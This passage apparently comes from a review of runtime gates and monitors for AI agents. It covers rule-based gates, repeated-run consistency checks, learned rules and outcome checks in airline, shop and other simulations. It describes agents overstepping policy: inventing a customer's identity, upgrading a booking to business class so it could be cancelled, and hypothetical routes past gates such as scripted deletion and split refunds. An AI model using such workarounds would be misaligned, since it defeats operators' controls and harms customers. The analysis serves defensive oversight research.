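Whether blocking a violation can raise this score also depends on the kind of violation. A forbidden cancellation makes the database wrong, so blocking it can turn a failure into a success, and the agent may need only to leave the booking alone to succeed. Skipping an identity check doesn't change the final database, so preventing it can't raise the score. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the agents followed the whole policy. An agent that invented a customer's identity and then made the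 right change would still count as successful.

The two studies also used different models and versions of the benchmark, so we can't tell how much each difference affected the results. But in the Agent-C tests, where the agent and tasks were the same, gates with exact rules also did much better than the language-model judge.

Programmed gates don't always help. In the shop simulation, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls, adding gates changed the number of successes from 40 to 37 in 64 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent may also fail to recover after a gate blocks it. In one airline task, the same gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues chose to let a call through if the gate's program crashes, which keeps the service running but removes the gate's protection.

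### Running the same agent several times

When no written rule applies, a monitor can compare an agent's repeated runs, much as it compares repeated answers. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models each answer 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and each agent could search for a passage, read it or give its final answer.

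When an agent used at most two different sequences of actions in its ten attempts, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right only 41% to 65% of the time. Part of the difference arises because agents act more consistently and answer better on easy questions. Adjusting for difficulty left the link between consistency and accuracy in place for three of the models but removed it for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

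Steady behaviour was a poor sign of accuracy on hard questions, which Mehta defined as those on which the models averaged less than 40%. Models behaved steadily on such questions in 61 cases, and the scoring program marked 52 of the answers wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul", which leaves roughly 36 real errors. Many errors were to be expected on questions this hard, but a monitor that accepted every answer given with steady behaviour would have passed them all.

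These errors are consistent, and an agent can make them by choosing the same bad first search every time. A majority vote among three attempts therefore improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three attempts agreed raised accuracy more for three of the models, to 87% or 88%, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by only about one point.

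This method suits agents that only look things up. Running a booking agent ten times could produce ten bookings, unless each run uses a separate copy of the database.

### Limits in open-ended work

Customer service suits gates because the agent has a short list of tools, a written policy covers the important ones, and the database contains most of the facts the rules need. An agent that manages files or writes software can take far more actions, and there may be no policy for most of them.

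With Soteria, the four models completed only 9% to 19% of the Toolathlon tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 8 of the 43 tasks, compared with 13 without a gate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 4 instead of 7. Most of the completions without a gate involved a violation, but some of these violations were minor. For example, one agent fetched the results of an experiment and wrote them to a file without looking at the folder first or reading the file back afterwards. The rules require both steps, whether or not the file is correct.

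The most obvious problem is that people can't foresee every harmful action. Soteria's Toolathlon rules forbid the command "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. But an agent that can run commands could write a short program that deletes the same folder, and a rule against "rm -rf" would not block it. Adding a rule for that program would leave many other ways to delete the folder.

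Harm can also result from several steps that each look normal. He and colleagues describe an agent without a gate that was asked to cancel two reservations. It upgraded one of them to business class and then cancelled it, because the airline allows business-class passengers to cancel. They regard this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, although the run got full marks on the benchmark. Soteria's gate would have required the agent to check for used flights before cancelling. But none of the gate's rules on cancelling or changing a reservation seems to forbid the upgrade, so an agent that made the check could probably still use the workaround.

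Rules about the order of calls can catch some harmful sequences, but only those someone has thought of. Suppose an agent may refund up to £50 at a time without approval, and it makes ten refunds of £45 to the same customer. Each one passes the £50 rule. Agent-C's rules relate one call to another, so they could limit the total only if the refund tool kept a running sum that the gate could read.

Gates also depend on information that may be missing or unreliable. In the airline simulation, a customer with insurance can cancel for health reasons. A gate can check that the customer has insurance and gave illness as the reason, but not that the customer is ill. Agent-C's identity rule, as printed, accepts a lookup with any of the order owner's email addresses, so a stranger who knows one could pass. Some other rules require the customer's approval, which the agent records by calling a dedicated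 tool, but the agent could mistakenly make that call without approval. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other program changes the database while Agent-C is checking a call. In a busy company, an order could change between the check and the action.

Adding rules to close these gaps also adds false alarms, which build up over a task as they do over a long text. If an agent makes 20 calls and five rules apply to each, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per rule gives a 39% chance that at least one call is wrongly blocked, assuming independent errors. Someone also has to update the rules whenever the policy or the tools change. Writing each of Soteria's three rule sets took a few hours, which is reasonable for an airline that will use the rules thousands of times, but not for a one-off task.

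Even a complete set of prohibitions would not ensure that an agent does the right thing, just as the graduation years in the first section satisfied every constraint but were wrong. An agent can refund the wrong item by a permitted method, or do nothing useful. With Soteria, GPT-5.4 mini broke no rules in the 114 shop tasks but failed 74 of them. In one run without a gate, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the customer, the order and the product, then passed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange.

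### Narrower permissions

Developers can reduce the risk of unforeseen actions by limiting what an agent is able to do. If a refund tool can only return money to the original payment method, no gate has to check the destination. Reddy and colleagues recommend building rules into the tools where possible. Developers can also give an agent that works with files access to one folder instead of the whole computer.

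An agent with narrow permissions can't do tasks that require more access. An agent that fixes software usually has to run programs, and a tool that can run any program allows a great many actions. Narrow permissions also don't stop an agent from combining tools it needs in harmful ways, such as those for upgrading and cancelling a reservation.

### Learning rules from the agent's failures

Software can also derive new rules from an agent's mistakes. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in several simulations, including ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out experiments through text commands. In one kind of task, the agent has to select the thermometer before the object it will measure. Selecting the object first can end the run immediately.

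MetaAct gives a language model the records of failed and successful runs. The model proposes a rule by filling in one of six templates, such as "do A before B" or "do not repeat an action that changed nothing". The software then replays the old runs to see what the rule would have blocked. It accepts the rule only if it would have done all of the following:

- blocked something in at least 30% of the failed runs
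- blocked no more than 15% of the actions that had an effect, counted over the successful runs and the better failed ones
- blocked no more than 10% of all actions in the successful runs

Finding a good rule requires the successful runs as well as the failed ones. In an early test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model was given only failed runs, and its proposed rule interfered with 61% of the successful runs.

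Zhao and colleagues compared an agent with no additional rules, one with the learned rules in its prompt, and one with those rules as a gate on its actions. The table shows the share of runs with a violation.

| Learned rules | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% |
| In the prompt | 70% | 39% |
| As a gate | 0% | 1% |

Telling the agent the rules had almost no effect on how often it broke them. The gate's near-zero violation rates are unsurprising, since the researchers counted violations with the same program that blocked them. The task scores, which run from 0 to 100, are better evidence. They rose by 10.1 points on ScienceWorld and 8.0 on WebShop. The ScienceWorld gain is uncertain because that test had only 60 runs. Compared with rules in the prompt, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 20 points.

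Testing the rules on old runs seems important. In the same study, AgentSpec used rules that a language model wrote and that were not tested this way. It completed none of the 100 WebShop tasks, while a simple agent without a gate completed 18. On a set of household tasks, AgentSpec completed 34% and the simple agent completed 80%.

MetaAct can also learn while the agent is working. Over 100 consecutive WebShop tasks, an agent that started with no learned rules had violations in 13% of runs, compared with 31% for an agent that didn't learn.

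But MetaAct learns a rule only after something has gone wrong. This is acceptable in a simulation, but much less so if the first mistake deletes a company's records. MetaAct also cannot learn a rule from a failure that fits none of its six templates. Open-ended tasks are especially difficult because they vary so much that an old failure may never recur in the same form.

### Checking the outcome as well as the steps

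Checking the outcome of a task can uncover harm that isn't visible in any single step. A monitor could compare the database before and after the task and detect that one customer received £450 in refunds, however many payments the agent made. It could also detect that a folder is missing, even if it doesn't recognise the command that deleted it.

Soteria already does some of this checking. It compares each tool's result with what the tool is supposed to do and stops if they don't match. It also requires agents to read back every file they write.

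Outside a benchmark, outcome checks rarely have a reference answer to compare with, so they need constraints of their own. They can also miss bad actions along the way. The benchmark's outcome check passed both the run with the invented John Doe and the run with the business-class upgrade. Checking the steps could have caught the invented name. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that accepts an identifier only if it appeared earlier in the session, but they did not test it.

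Outcome checks can prevent harm only if they happen before the changes become final. For example, an agent can edit a copy of a folder, and the software can replace the original once the copy passes the check. This isn't possible for actions with immediate effects outside the system, such as sending an email, so a gate or a person has to approve those in advance.
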